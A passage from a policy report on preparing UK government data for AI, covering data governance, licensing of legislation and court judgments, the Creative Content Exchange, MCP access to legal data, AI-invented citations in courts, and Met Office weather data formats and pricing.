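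Governance is probably the hardest part. Each dataset should have a named owner, someone to deal with problems, controls on who can see what, and a written legal basis for its use. For personal data, a department may also need a data protection impact assessment, which records the risks to people and how the department will reduce them. One DSIT team needed more than a year to align privacy notices across departments before it could start using AI to analyse public consultations. The Incubator for AI found that public bodies interpreted data protection law inconsistently. The consultancy esynergy warned that decisions can default to "no" when senior managers haven't said how much risk they will accept. This is broadly consistent with what the permanent secretaries told Global Government Forum about perceived risk.

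The checklist is better suited to data that a department uses itself than to data it publishes for others. An AI team should know exactly which task the data supports, and a named person should approve each use. But a council that publishes a table openly can't know who will use it or for what, and it has no power to approve each use. It can, however, describe the table well enough for a stranger to use it safely. The guidelines also come with no deadline and no money for the work.

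### An illustration: a council's pothole table

Everything in this example is invented. A council publishes a spreadsheet called "Potholes", in which the cell "North" is merged across three rows and "South" across two. A program reading a merged cell usually finds its value in the top row and blanks underneath, so the data arrives like this:

| Area | Ward | Cat | No. | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
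| North | Ashby | A | 42 | 6.3 |
| | Birch End | B | 17 | 1.7 |
| | Colne | A | 999 | |
| South | Dunmere | A | 30 | 4.5 |
| | Elmfield | C | 8 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 97 | 12.9 |

Suppose someone asks an AI system how many potholes the council repaired in the north last year. A program that selects the rows marked "North" finds only Ashby and returns 42. If asked which ward had the most repairs, it returns Colne, with 999, the number council staff enter when a ward has sent no figures. If it adds up the whole column, it gets 1,193, because it includes the 999 and counts the total as another ward.

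The letters can mislead people too. A and B are the council's codes for who did the repairs, but most people in Britain would take them for classes of road. Costs are in thousands of pounds, so Ashby's 42 repairs appear to have cost £6.30 rather than £6,300. The file has no date, so "last year" is a guess.

A good model would catch some of this. It might well notice that 999 is impossible when the total is 97. But no model, however good, can work out from this file which year it covers or what C stands for. The repaired table looks like this:

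| ward_id | ward | area | year_ending | repaired_by | repairs | cost_gbp | status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01 | Ashby | North | 2026-03-31 | Council staff | 42 | 6300 | Complete |
| W02 | Birch End | North | 2026-03-31 | Main contractor | 17 | 1700 | Complete |
| W03 | Colne | North | 2026-03-31 | Council staff | | | No return |
| W04 | Dunmere | South | 2026-03-31 | Council staff | 30 | 4500 | Complete |
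| W05 | Elmfield | South | 2026-03-31 | Reserve contractor | 8 | 400 | Complete |

Its metadata record travels with it:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Pothole repairs by ward, April 2025 to March 2026 |
| Publisher | The council's highways team, with a contact address |
| Coverage | All five wards, one row per ward per year |
| Definitions | "repairs" counts potholes filled, not potholes reported; "cost_gbp" is in pounds |
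| Rule behind the data | The council fills only holes at least 40 mm deep |
| Known problems | Colne sent no figures, so any total for the north or the whole council is too low |
| Source | Repair crews' job sheets, added up by ward |
| Updates | Version 1.0, published 1 June 2026; next due June 2027 |
| Licence | Open Government Licence v3.0 |

The system can now answer that the council made at least 59 repairs in the north in the year to March 2026, with data for Colne missing. The definition of "repairs" also helps prevent the mistake of assuming that Ashby has the worst roads because it has the most repairs, when it may just have the quickest crew.

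Five rows are enough for lookups and simple sums, but not for training a model to predict where potholes will form. A developer training such a model would want a row for every repair, with its date, location and road type. The council may well have all this on its job sheets.

### What the licences allow

Copyright and a related database right protect much of what the government publishes, so a developer usually needs a licence to copy it, even if the data is well organised. The standard terms, set out in the National Archives' *Open Government Licence for public sector information*, let anyone in the world copy, adapt and publish the material and build commercial products with it, permanently and for free. The licence doesn't mention AI, but the permission is broad enough to cover all three uses. A company doesn't have to register or publish its model. According to the National Archives'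 overview of the scheme, *Open Government Licence*, this licence is the default for Crown bodies, such as government departments, and they need special authority to use other terms.

The licence's main condition is that users acknowledge the source. A chatbot that looks up a figure can link to the source beside its answer. A model trained on thousands of datasets can't credit them all in every reply, but a developer with too many sources to list may instead link to a page that names them. The licence does not cover personal data, so a name in a published file remains subject to data protection law.

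The National Archives publishes both legislation and court judgments, but on different terms. Nearly all legislation is under the Open Government Licence, and the legislation site's *data reuse documentation* encourages crawling and bulk access for commercial and non-commercial purposes. Judgments on the Find Case Law website are under the National Archives' *Open Justice Licence v2.0*, which lets anyone read, copy and publish them, and sell products that include them. The licence does not cover "computational analysis", which requires separate permission.

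The National Archives' *When you need permission* gives AI training, text mining, bulk data extraction and statistics across the whole collection as examples of computational analysis, which requires a licence. A developer therefore needs a licence to train on judgments, and almost certainly to build a searchable index of them for lookups. It is less clear whether an AI assistant that fetches one judgment at a time needs a licence, because downloading single judgments as needed is not among the examples. The National Archives advises people to ask if they are unsure.

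The difference is mostly due to privacy. Statutes rarely mention private individuals, whereas a judgment can include details of someone's divorce, debts or crimes. Anyone can already read a judgment, but they have to go and find it. Licence holders must not let search engines index the text, because it could then appear whenever an employer searched for that person's name. They must also stop using judgments that the courts withdraw. This is easy enough for a system that looks judgments up, but a developer can't simply delete one judgment from a trained model.

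Applying is free. The National Archives' *What you need to apply for a licence* lists 29 questions, and applicants must explain how they will meet nine principles that the Ministry of Justice set in 2023, on matters such as privacy, bias and respect for the courts. Applicants must also accept that the collection is incomplete, so counting the cases on the site does not give the number of cases in the courts.

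Most applicants seem to succeed. *Find case law licenses*, the National Archives' reply to a freedom of information request, lists 34 standard licences, which last five years, and six one-year research licences granted by April 2025. The recipients included LexisNexis, the University of Oxford and several small companies building legal assistants. The National Archives had refused one application, for a tool that would give a yes or no answer on whether a named person had a serious criminal record. It explained in a later reply, *Transactional and R&D licences*, that the tool could undermine the law on spent convictions and that a "no" would prove nothing when so many judgments are missing. The figures do not show how many people were put off by the form. Supervision of licence holders is fairly light for material this sensitive. Asked how it monitored them, the National Archives described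 a register of expiry dates and a mailing list about withdrawn judgments.

Third-party rights also limit reuse. A public body can't license material it doesn't own, and government datasets often contain some, as HM Land Registry's maps do. Even legislation.gov.uk is affected. Its *Licensing and copyright* page explains that users of laws originating in the EU must credit the EU as well as the Crown, and that special conditions may apply to some documents, such as the International Accounting Standards. Westlaw, a commercial legal publisher, supplied many of the older regulations and also requires a credit. The site labels those documents in their metadata, so a program can pick them out. Without such labels, a developer has to investigate each file or risk infringing someone's rights.

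### The Creative Content Exchange

Third-party rights are a much bigger problem in museums and libraries, where an institution may own a letter or photograph while somebody else owns the copyright. The Creative Content Exchange, the pilot marketplace in the January 2026 announcement, would let AI companies and other organisations license digitised collections with the rights already cleared. The government first proposed it in June 2025. The 12 institutions taking part include the Natural History Museum, the National Library of Scotland, Kew Gardens, the V&A and the National Archives, according to the Museums Association's *Museums to take part in AI marketplace pilot* (2026). The exchange is separate from the National Data Library's website, where the data is free.

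The Natural History Museum runs the pilot. Its template contract, *Agreement for Participation in the Creative Content Exchange Project* (2026), shows how a sale would work. The museum decides which organisations may browse the platform. If a company wants the National Library of Scotland's maps, for example, the library decides whether to approve the company, sets the terms and signs a licence with it directly. The library can refuse if it sees a material risk, but must discuss the refusal with the museum first. It keeps its rights and can license the same maps elsewhere. It pays no fee during the pilot, but must clear third-party rights at its own expense and collect its own payments.

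The Creative Content Exchange would give institutions a place to advertise their content, but they would still have to do most of the work, including the slow and costly job of tracing copyright owners. UKRI's funding notice, *R&D MAP Creative Content Exchange pilot*, offers early participants up to £125,000 each for legal, technical and other preparation, in projects ending by 30 April 2027.

The government expected a working pilot platform in summer 2026. On 23 July, UKRI's *Creative Content Exchange* page still described the platform as under development and the scheme as a test of whether such a marketplace could work. The museum's template agreement runs until 31 December 2026, then renews automatically unless one side gives notice. UKRI wants the exchange to support itself commercially by 2030.

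Its prospects also depend on copyright law. If AI companies could lawfully train on whatever they found online, they would have less reason to pay for it. They might still pay for high-quality files, good descriptions and legal certainty, but probably less. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) considers four policy options and alternative approaches.

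### Free reuse or payment

The public has already paid for government data through taxes, and an extra copy costs almost nothing to supply. Charging for it would matter little to the largest AI companies but could shut out a start-up, a charity or a student. It would also encourage developers to use free sources instead, and people would get worse answers about their own laws and public services. Denmark's experience with address data suggests that the benefits of giving data away can far exceed the income from selling it. For museums and archives, free access is also part of their mission, which Creative Commons' *Open Heritage in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes as grounded in broad public access to a shared resource.

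The case for charging starts from the same economics, since data is cheap to copy but expensive to create, and someone has to keep paying for the first copy. Day's *Help us improve Government Licensing guidance*, written for the National Archives, points out that private owners can withdraw their material or restrict its use, while public bodies have to make much of theirs available. AI companies can therefore profit from public work without contributing to its upkeep, and may even make that upkeep more expensive. The Museums Association's *Sector warned of ‘acute threat’ posed by AI scraping bots* (2026) reports a white paper's finding that industrial-scale bot traffic was imposing substantial costs on cultural institutions. Richard Deverell, Kew's director, hopes income from its collections will help pay for biodiversity research. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, has argued that institutions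 would share more if they could see "value in it", as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. Charging companies might also reassure people like those in the Ipsos groups, who disliked the idea of firms profiting from public data.

The argument for free reuse is much stronger for laws, statistics and other records that public bodies have to produce anyway. A museum has a better case for charging if the income could pay to digitise a collection that would otherwise stay in boxes. Bot traffic also costs public bodies money, but they could deal with that by limiting requests or charging for very heavy use rather than for the data itself. One alternative to a price is CC Signals, which Creative Commons proposed in June 2025 as a system for setting out how those who use material in AI should give something back. The National Archives has since asked publishers and users of public data how well its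 licensing guidance works now that so much of the use is automated.

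## Legal data from the National Archives and AI guidance for small businesses

Small business owners can read almost any British law free online, but they may not know which one to read, and a solicitor can cost more than the problem seems to be worth. DSIT hoped that the legal project it announced in January 2026 would eventually help these owners with "admin like employment contracts or procurement from abroad". To support the idea, DSIT wrote in its update that smaller British businesses "rack up costs of £13.6 billion a year" by failing to address legal issues.

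### Where the £13.6 billion comes from

DSIT gave no source for the figure, which almost certainly comes from a YouGov survey that LawBite, an online legal company, commissioned and released in May 2017. London Loves Business' *YouGov Survey shows UK SMEs encounter eight legal issues a year* (2017) gives the same total and adds that the Centre for Economics and Business Research (Cebr), a consultancy, analysed the answers at the end of 2016. The figure was therefore about nine years old when DSIT stated it in the present tense. LawBite sells legal help to small firms, so it had a reason to want a large figure.

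LawBite's partnerships manager described the method in *Failing to take care of legal issues costing UK SMEs £13.6 billion*, an article on the website of Crunch, an accountancy firm. YouGov asked businesses how much they had lost through legal issues, including tax, regulation, software, suppliers and disputes, and Cebr did the economic analysis. The manager called the total an "upper estimate", as did *Could better legal cover save your business money?* from Start Up Loans, a government-backed lender. DSIT left out that qualification. Both LawBite and DSIT blamed neglect for all the losses, although a firm can take excellent advice and still lose money in a dispute.

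None of these articles gives the number of businesses in the survey, and the figures they give are hard to reconcile. If some five million firms each have eight issues a year, that makes 40 million issues, and £13.6 billion works out at £340 an issue. Yet 43% of the issues respondents had experienced cost £5,000 or more, and those alone would put the average above £2,000. Perhaps the firms in the survey were larger or more troubled than most, and Cebr corrected for this in the total while LawBite publicised the uncorrected averages. Firms with fewer than ten staff, which make up the great majority of British businesses, reported only three issues a year.

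Other estimates vary widely. In *The legal needs of small businesses*, the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, put the financial impact of small businesses' legal problems in 2017 at £40 billion. In a later press release from the board, *New research reveals the legal struggles facing small businesses*, the chair of the Federation of Small Businesses said disputes alone cost small companies at least £11.6 billion a year. LawBite's figure for disputes was £1.7 billion.

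There is much better evidence that small firms need legal help than there is for any of these sums. Legal Futures' *LSB urges Citizens Advice-style service for small businesses* reports that the board surveyed 10,228 owners and managers of firms with up to 49 employees, and that 32% had faced a legal issue within a year. Law Gazette reported that in an earlier survey of 9,703 small businesses, owners took only 12% of their legal problems to a solicitors' firm, and more than half of respondents dealt with problems alone. The board proposed a support service modelled on Citizens Advice, the charity network that gives the public free advice. None of the surveys shows how much money AI guidance would save, because that depends on how often the guidance is right and whether owners act on it.

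### The law the National Archives holds

The National Archives structures both its legislation and its court judgments for software as well as for people.

Legislation.gov.uk covers Acts of Parliament, the regulations ministers make under them, and the laws of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Each law has a permanent identifier made up of its type, year and number. The Employment Rights Act 1996, for example, is ukpga/1996/18, meaning chapter 18 of the UK public general Acts of 1996. Adding "section/86" leads to the rules on notice. MateMatic's *gb-eli-mcp*, a program that connects AI assistants to the site, uses these identifiers to give users citations they can verify. The text is also available in XML, a format that labels every heading, section and subsection, so a program can pick out one rule and detect where it ends.

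Laws are harder to handle than most documents because they keep amending one another. For example, a Welsh Act of 2012 in *ipfs uk laws*, a copy of the legislation data, contains an instruction to replace a subsection of an earlier law. For much of the collection, the National Archives' editors put the new words into the old law so that people can easily read the current rule. According to MCPBundles' *UK Legislation*, the manual for another connecting program, the data also records amendments, repeals and substitutions. An AI developer who collected the Acts from ordinary web pages would get a mixture of old and new text, often without knowing which applied.

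Judgments matter because judges decide what disputed words in a statute mean. Developers can download individual judgments from the Find Case Law site as XML, but not in bulk, as someone making a freedom of information request to The National Archives observed. Most AI uses also need a separate licence, which is free. County courts hear most small commercial claims, but few of their judgments are published, so the database is weakest on the disputes that small firms such as cafés are most likely to have.

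Even a complete collection would answer only some of the questions DSIT had in mind. An owner who asks for an employment contract wants a document to sign, but the statute mostly sets minimum terms. Much of the plain-language guidance comes from other public bodies, such as HMRC and the workplace advice service Acas. In a dispute with a supplier, the most important text is usually the contract, a private document that the collection wouldn't include. Another country's law may apply to purchases from abroad.

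### What GDS found

GDS and the National Archives finished their discovery phase in April 2026, and GDS described the results in a June blog post, *Data maturity* (2026). They had started by assessing the National Archives' "data maturity", which means whether its data is good enough for the job and whether its people, processes and rules can keep it that way. A department with a flawless dataset could still score badly if the only person who understood it was about to retire.

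The first of GDS's three main findings was that the National Archives' legal data is "already close to being AI ready". The data is high quality, and the organisation has the skills and leadership to look after it. This undermines the project's reasoning that preparing the data would make AI legal help possible. If the data was nearly ready all along, and any company could already use the legislation for free, the main obstacle must be something else.

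GDS also found that technology is changing very quickly, and warned public bodies against spending heavily on tools that others may soon overtake. It therefore didn't build a chatbot, which would have had to compete with the largest AI companies on a fraction of their budget. Tools built by others support this view. Besides the programs from MateMatic and MCPBundles, a developer has released *uk-legal-mcp*, which connects AI assistants to case law, legislation, parliamentary debates and tax data through 24 tools, 23 of which need no registration key. A government chatbot would also have needed retesting whenever its underlying model changed, whereas accurate text with stable identifiers is useful to every model.

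The drawback is that the government has little control over how well private assistants answer or what they charge. GDS's remaining finding, which partly addresses this, was that government could add the most value by building tools and standards for checking whether AI answers are trustworthy. A café owner can't easily tell a good legal answer from a confident bad one, and a company that sells the answers may not judge them impartially. Independent evidence is also scarce. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review of administrative, civil and family justice in the UK for the Nuffield Foundation, concluded that AI is spreading through the justice system in England and Wales faster than anyone can independently evaluate its full effects on the public.

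GDS had set out to learn whether AI "could be relied on when it matters most to citizens and businesses". None of the three findings answers that question, though the third identifies it as work for the next phase.

GDS describes the discovery as a pilot that other public bodies can repeat. They can probably repeat the method, but few will get such a good result, because preserving and publishing records is the National Archives' main job, while a benefits office or a highways department exists mainly to do other work.

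### One question, step by step

GDS was particularly interested in MCP, the open standard for connecting AI applications to databases. Suppose a café owner in Leeds asks an AI assistant how much notice to give when dismissing a barista who has worked there for six years and four months. The assistant has an MCP connection to a source of legislation.

1. The assistant connects to the legislation server, a program that handles requests to the database. The server replies with a list of its tools and what each one does. MCPBundles, for instance, offers one tool that searches laws by title, another that returns a law's table of contents and another that fetches a single section.
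2. The assistant gives the model the owner's question together with the list of tools. The model works out that it needs employment law and writes a request to search for "employment rights".
3. The assistant passes the request to the server, which finds the Employment Rights Act 1996. The model then asks for the table of contents, spots section 86 on minimum notice, and asks for that section.
4. The server returns the text of the section, with notes on any amendments.
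5. The model applies the rule. For someone with between two and twelve years' service, the employer must give at least a week's notice for each full year, so the answer is six weeks. The model adds that the contract may require more, and links to section 86.

The standard covers how the assistant and the server exchange messages, so developers do not have to write a separate connection for every pairing of assistant and database. It does not affect how well the model chooses a section or reasons from it. A model could fetch the right page and misread it, or stop at the first plausible law it found. The owner's main protection is the link, which lets them check the six weeks in about a minute.

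The answer is correct, but it may not be what the owner most needed to know. Dismissing someone after six years without a fair reason and a fair procedure can lead to a claim for unfair dismissal, which could cost far more than six weeks' wages. Section 86 doesn't cover unfair dismissal, and the owner didn't ask about it. A solicitor would have started by asking why the barista had to go. A good assistant might ask too, but connecting it to the statute won't ensure that it does.

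The government already runs an experimental server of this kind, *Lex API*, from its Incubator for AI. It lets assistants such as Claude and Microsoft Copilot search UK legislation by meaning as well as by exact words, so someone asking about sacking an employee could find a section on termination of employment. According to Glama, a directory of MCP servers, the incubator built it with support from the National Archives and the Ministry of Justice. Lex covers legislation from 1267 onwards and is complete from 1963. The incubator used a language model to transcribe some older Acts from scanned pages, and warns that nobody has independently verified the transcriptions. It labels them in the results and advises users to check the source when accuracy is critical. It also tells users not to build working services on Lex, and limits each user to 1,000 requests an hour. GDS did not mention Lex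 in its account of the legal project.

### The hackathon

GDS held a hackathon to test MCP with legal data, in partnership with the Department for Business and Trade and the Ministry of Justice. The 40 participants were lawyers, policymakers, data scientists and engineers from universities, the civil service and smaller companies. GDS reported "early evidence" that MCP made a "significant positive difference" to the quality of AI outputs.

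It published no measurements to support this. Its account doesn't give the questions, the models, the scoring method or the share of answers that were wrong with and without MCP. The claim is believable, since a model given the text of the statute should usually do better than one relying on its training data. But the 40 participants were not the most detached judges, having just worked on the system themselves, and nobody outside the event can tell how much errors fell.

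The measured benefit of MCP also depends on what GDS compared it with. Many assistants can now search the web and open the relevant page of legislation.gov.uk, so an official connection may improve on web search much less than it improves on memory. GDS could test this convincingly by having one model answer the same few hundred questions in three ways: from memory, with web search and with MCP. Lawyers would then mark the answers without knowing which method produced them. Some questions should be traps, such as those about a repealed rule or one that differs in Scotland.

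*Using single sign on and MCP to safely connect AI* (Mills and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how the Department for Business and Trade used MCP to connect its AI tools to live customer records, with staff members' existing logins controlling access. Mills and Chernbumroong say this greatly improved the ability of the department's investment advisers to support businesses. Connecting AI to legislation is simpler because none of it is confidential.

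### Invented law in the courts

Invented citations are the best-documented failure of legal AI. A language model produces likely text, so it can easily produce a plausible case name, date and court reference whether or not the case exists.

At least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found them by searching published judgments and shared its search with the Guardian. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises the results. In a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on an AI-invented ruling attributed to a senior judge. In an insolvency case, a junior solicitor took a quotation from a chatbot that was attributed to a nonexistent statute, according to *Zakon i Biznes*, a Ukrainian legal newspaper that also covered the Guardian's report.

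Lee (2026) gives a longer list in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. Lee, a barrister, knew of two or three British cases in February 2025 and expected better technology to have solved the problem by now. By 28 October 2026 the list had 100 entries. Employment tribunals, where a dismissed barista would bring a claim, account for 24% of them, the largest share. In 64% of the entries, the people responsible had no lawyer. Lee counts unrepresented companies and lawyers acting for themselves in this group. Another 18% involved lawyers or law firms, and the rest were mixed or unclear.

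Neither count is an error rate, because nobody knows how many people used AI in court without trouble. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases, and warns that the figures can't show which group makes more mistakes. But both lists also miss errors that never reached a court or that nobody noticed. For example, if a café owner gets a wrong answer about notice and the barista never complains, neither list will include the mistake.

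Web search has not eliminated the problem. The Crown Prosecution Service cited a nonexistent Court of Appeal case when recording its decision to continue prosecuting a child, and the Guardian reported that an AI-generated search summary may have supplied the reference. *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the judges said the prosecutor's explanation made no difference to the outcome.

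Small businesses may also have to answer legal claims written with AI. In Law360's *Property Lawyers Battle Flood Of AI-Generated Claims*, real-estate lawyers described a surge in long and often meritless challenges that mix invented law with valid grievances. Brett Dixon, the president of the Law Society, complained of getting 60 rambling pages from a commercial AI system instead of three considered pages from a lawyer, according to *Zakon i Biznes*. A café that saves £300 on a solicitor's letter could easily spend more than that answering a 60-page claim. DSIT did not allow for this cost in its case for the project.

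### Which errors official data could prevent

A connection to the National Archives' data would help most with detecting invented legislation. Every law has an identifier, so a program can check whether a cited Act exists and contains the quoted words. This check would probably have caught the nonexistent statute that the insolvency solicitor cited.

The check is less reliable for judgments, because a citation missing from Find Case Law may refer to an invented case or to a real decision that the database lacks. Treating every missing case as fake would wrongly accuse some honest people, but ignoring missing cases would let many fakes through. A tool could still tell the user that it hadn't found the case, which the barrister in the oil dispute seems not to have known.

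Official data would also help AI models avoid describing out-of-date law. Parliament passed a new Employment Rights Act in December 2025, and its provisions take effect in stages. A model trained before then would describe the old rules, while one trained afterwards might present a change as current before it had started. The official record can show which rules are in force, provided the model checks the dates and the National Archives' editors have caught up with the latest amendments. A copy of the data is more likely to be out of date than the original. Lex, for example, updates its bulk files once a week.

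The law also varies within the UK. The Employment Rights Act's rules on notice don't extend to Northern Ireland, which has its own legislation. General-purpose models are also trained on a lot of American and other foreign law. *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) describes guidance telling judges in England and Wales that AI output may not represent their law "even if it purports to". They must check it against primary sources. An official connection speeds up that checking, and the model can do some of it before the user sees the answer.

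A model may still cite a real section that doesn't support its claim, overlook an exception elsewhere in the Act, or answer the question about notice and leave out unfair dismissal. A program can verify that a citation exists, but deciding whether an answer is sound and complete takes legal judgement. GDS's proposed evaluation work would be most valuable and most difficult here. A real link can make a bad answer more convincing. Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, has warned that people's gradual loss of the ability to notice the machine's errors is a greater danger than the errors themselves.

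### Who pays for a wrong answer

If the café owner gives two weeks' notice because a chatbot recommended it, the barista can claim the other four weeks' pay from the café. The owner could try to recover the money from the AI company, but its terms of use will probably exclude or limit its liability. The National Archives won't pay either, because the Open Government Licence excludes liability for errors in the data. Providers of free guidance usually exclude liability too. Start Up Loans ended its article encouraging owners to consult lawyers with a notice that the article wasn't legal advice and that the company accepted no liability for losses.

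If a solicitor in private practice gave the same advice, the client could sue for negligence and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) could investigate, and using AI would be no defence. Solicitors in private practice must also carry insurance. In August 2026 the SRA was investigating possible misuse of AI by solicitors and was concerned about inaccurate citations, supervision and confidentiality (Dino, 2026, *UK Solicitors Regulation Authority investigates potential AI misuse by solicitors*). The large firm Pinsent Masons had referred itself to the SRA that May over "hallucinations" in court, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026). In September the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal struck off a registered foreign lawyer who had used misleading AI-generated quotations and citations in his own defence (Rose, 2026, *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*).

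The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, consulted until April 2026 on the use of AI in preparing court documents. One proposal, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI in the Courtroom*, was that expert witnesses should confirm that their reports identify and explain any AI use beyond administrative tasks. In October the council recommended that witnesses of fact in civil cases declare that AI had not generated or influenced the content of their statements.

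All of this applies to lawyers and to people already in court. It does little for a business owner who asks an AI assistant for advice, which is the use DSIT had in mind in January. An owner who saves money by not hiring a lawyer also loses the protection of the lawyer's insurance.

Official evaluation could make liability a more pressing issue. If an assistant met a published government standard, business owners would reasonably trust it more. But an assistant that answered 95% of test questions correctly would still get one in twenty wrong. GDS has not explained who, if anyone, would compensate a business that relied on a wrong answer.

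### The alpha phase

GDS announced in June 2026 that the project was moving into alpha. It planned to test different approaches, do more work on MCP and explore how good data management reduces the risks of opening data to AI. It also promised to launch a revised data maturity service "shortly", based on a framework from 2023. By early December it appeared to have published no results from the alpha and had set no date for a legal guidance service for small businesses.

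## Met Office data for businesses and councils

The weather project began with far more data than the legal project, whose text was already free and nearly ready for AI. Much of the weather data was in files that few people can open. DSIT wanted to explore where this data, with AI tools and computing time, could help more organisations plan around local weather. For example, it might help a café decide whether to stock hot chocolate or ice cream, or a council decide which roads to grit.

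In its press release, DSIT described a narrower job, with researchers testing how to convert the data into formats that suit AI tools. They could succeed at this without changing how any council grits its roads. How much the project helps therefore depends on whether the data's current format is what stops people from using it.

### The claim that one in five businesses lost money

DSIT justified the project by saying that more than one in five British businesses reported losing money in 2024 because of storms and severe weather. It gave no source. The ONS's regular business survey would be an obvious candidate, but *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2024), the October bulletin with a section on climate, does not contain the figure. It does report that 21% of businesses were worried about their supply chains, but mainly because of trade barriers, shipping disruption and international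 conflict. DSIT may have used the bulletin's more detailed dataset or a different survey.

The nearest published figures cover only transport and storage. London Loves Business' *2024's severe weather has had major impact on UK transportation & storage* (2024) reports from the ONS survey that 17.8% of firms in that industry had suffered weather damage to their physical infrastructure, and that storms had affected the operations of 9.3%. Neither figure measures lost money. DSIT's figure is plausible because businesses can lose money to bad weather without suffering damage, as a café does when a wet July keeps customers off its terrace.

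Other surveys give much higher numbers because they cover a broader range of disruption. BusinessGreen's *Four in five UK businesses hit by climate disruption* covers any kind of disruption, which could include a late delivery. Ecologi, an environmental consultancy, published the underlying survey, which covered 1,600 firms and a two-year period, according to BusinessGreen's *From Risk to Reward*.

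None of these figures shows how much of the loss better data would prevent. In November 2026 BusinessGreen reported an Ordnance Survey poll in which business leaders said a lack of data was holding back their efforts to prepare for climate risks. Ordnance Survey sells data, so it has an interest in that finding. A new data format would do little for the 56% of businesses that said in the ONS survey they weren't concerned about the effect of climate change on them, or for the quarter of transport and storage firms that blamed cost for their failure to adapt.

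### What the data consists of

Observations record past conditions and come from weather stations, ships, buoys and rainfall radar. Forecasts estimate the weather over the next hours or days, and climate projections estimate how conditions will change over decades at different levels of global warming. A council would use a forecast to plan tonight's gritting and a projection to decide how large a new drain should be.

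A forecasting model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how conditions at each point will change. The points are about 2 km apart in the Met Office's main UK model and about 10 km apart in its global model. A "deterministic" forecast is a single run of the model, while an "ensemble" is many runs from slightly different starting conditions. If 30 of 100 runs produced frost, the raw chance of frost would be 30%, though forecasters usually adjust such figures based on what has happened in the past.

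The Met Office gives the grid size of its global forecast model as 2,560 by 1,920, or about 4.9 million points. A full run covers a week in 89 time steps for most types of measurement, so temperature at a single height takes up nearly 440 million numbers. The model runs four times a day, although two of the runs cover a shorter period. When the Met Office put two years of UK and global forecasts on Microsoft's Planetary Computer, a cloud platform for environmental data, the archive came to over 600 terabytes, enough to fill about 600 ordinary laptops.

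The files are also in specialist formats, mainly NetCDF and GRIB2. These store numbers in blocks arranged by latitude, longitude, height and time, which suits a meteorologist with the right software. Spreadsheet programs can't normally open them, and an Excel sheet holds only about a million rows, too few to list one hour of global temperatures. The café owner needs perhaps three of these numbers and has no easy way to extract them.

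### Converting it for AI

The right conversion for any government dataset depends on what the AI system will do. To train a model, developers mostly need to rearrange the files. Open Climate Fix's *Met Office UK Deterministic Dataset (Zarr Format)* contains part of the UK forecast, converted from NetCDF to Zarr. It is available on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Zarr splits a large block of numbers into small pieces, so a program can load southern England at noon without reading the rest of the country. Open Climate Fix chose the variables it needed for uses such as solar power forecasting, and other developers may need different ones.

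An AI assistant that answers questions needs a tool that finds the right place and time and returns a few labelled values. MCPBundles, which is not affiliated with the Met Office, has already built one. It connects assistants to the Met Office's forecasts for individual places, which are hourly for two days and daily for seven. MCPBundles also connects assistants to UK legislation.

Turning gridded weather data into prose is harder. In a six-week experiment with Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Met Office tested whether AI could draft the Shipping Forecast, the terse bulletin for sailors. In one method, the team converted the data into an intermediate text and gave that to a language model. In the other, the team encoded a day of hourly maps as video and trained a model to write the bulletin from it. The first method matched 62% of the exact words human forecasters used, and the second matched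 52%. Word matching is a crude test because a forecast can be right in different words. However, the bulletin's vocabulary is so strict that a changed word often means different weather. The Met Office has no plans to use either method for the published Shipping Forecast.

Labels can also become misleading when data is converted. One set of projections on Open Net Zero, a catalogue of climate and energy data, has a field for cooling degree days (a measure of how much cooling buildings need) at 2.5°C of global warming. The field's display name is "CDD 2.5 median", but its name in the file is "CDD_25_median" because field names there omit the decimal point. A program without the accompanying notes could misread this as 25°C of warming. The Met Office also changes its formats. From late January 2026 it altered the precision of its global forecast files, added new measurements and replaced an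 existing one, so anyone with a converter had to check that it still worked.

### What is free and what costs money

Much of the data was already open before the project began. The Met Office's *Third party data channels* lists forecasts, observations and radar data that anyone can download from AWS for free, including forecasts with probabilities. The Met Office charges for some of the same data through its Weather DataHub, an API that lets customers request only the region, time and measurements they want. The prices below come from the Met Office's *Atmospheric pricing*, for data on a grid, and *Site-specific pricing*, for individual places. A Met Office guide to its services sets out the terms for observations.

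| Data | Free | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts on a grid | Files on AWS and Microsoft's platform; 1 GB a month through the API | £14 a month for 10 GB, rising to £663 for 600 GB, with larger plans by invoice |
| Standard forecasts for one place | 360 API requests a day | £8 a month for 900 requests a day, rising to £420 for 72,000 |
| Forecasts for one place with probabilities | Files on AWS; a 30-day API trial | £8 a month for 550 requests a day, rising to £16,260 for 1.2 million |
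| Hourly UK land observations | Files on AWS; no licence fee | An annual fee for direct delivery |
| Historical records and climate projections | Online archives and the Climate Data Portal | Specialist analysis |

The Met Office provides less help with the free files. It describes its global forecast on AWS as unsupported and advises against using it for "any critical business purposes". The files also usually appear three to six hours after the model's start time. Paying customers are largely buying convenience. Similarly, data from ECMWF, the European forecasting centre, has been free under an open licence since October 2025, but ECMWF may still charge for delivering it.

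These prices are unlikely to stop a café or a council from using the data. A café that checks one forecast each morning stays well within the free allowance. If each request covers one point, a council that wants hourly probabilities for 50 points on its roads would make 1,200 requests a day and pay £55 a month before tax. The charges matter more to a start-up with thousands of customers. The Met Office announced on its *Weather DataHub* that card subscriptions to forecast model data would rise by roughly 8% from November 2025.

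The Met Office also sells tailored data and analysis. According to its *Pricing Schedule*, it sets those prices case by case, taking account of the market and its competitors. The project is slightly at odds with this business, because some customers might stop paying the Met Office to interpret raw forecasts if AI tools made them easy to use.

### When gritting a road pays

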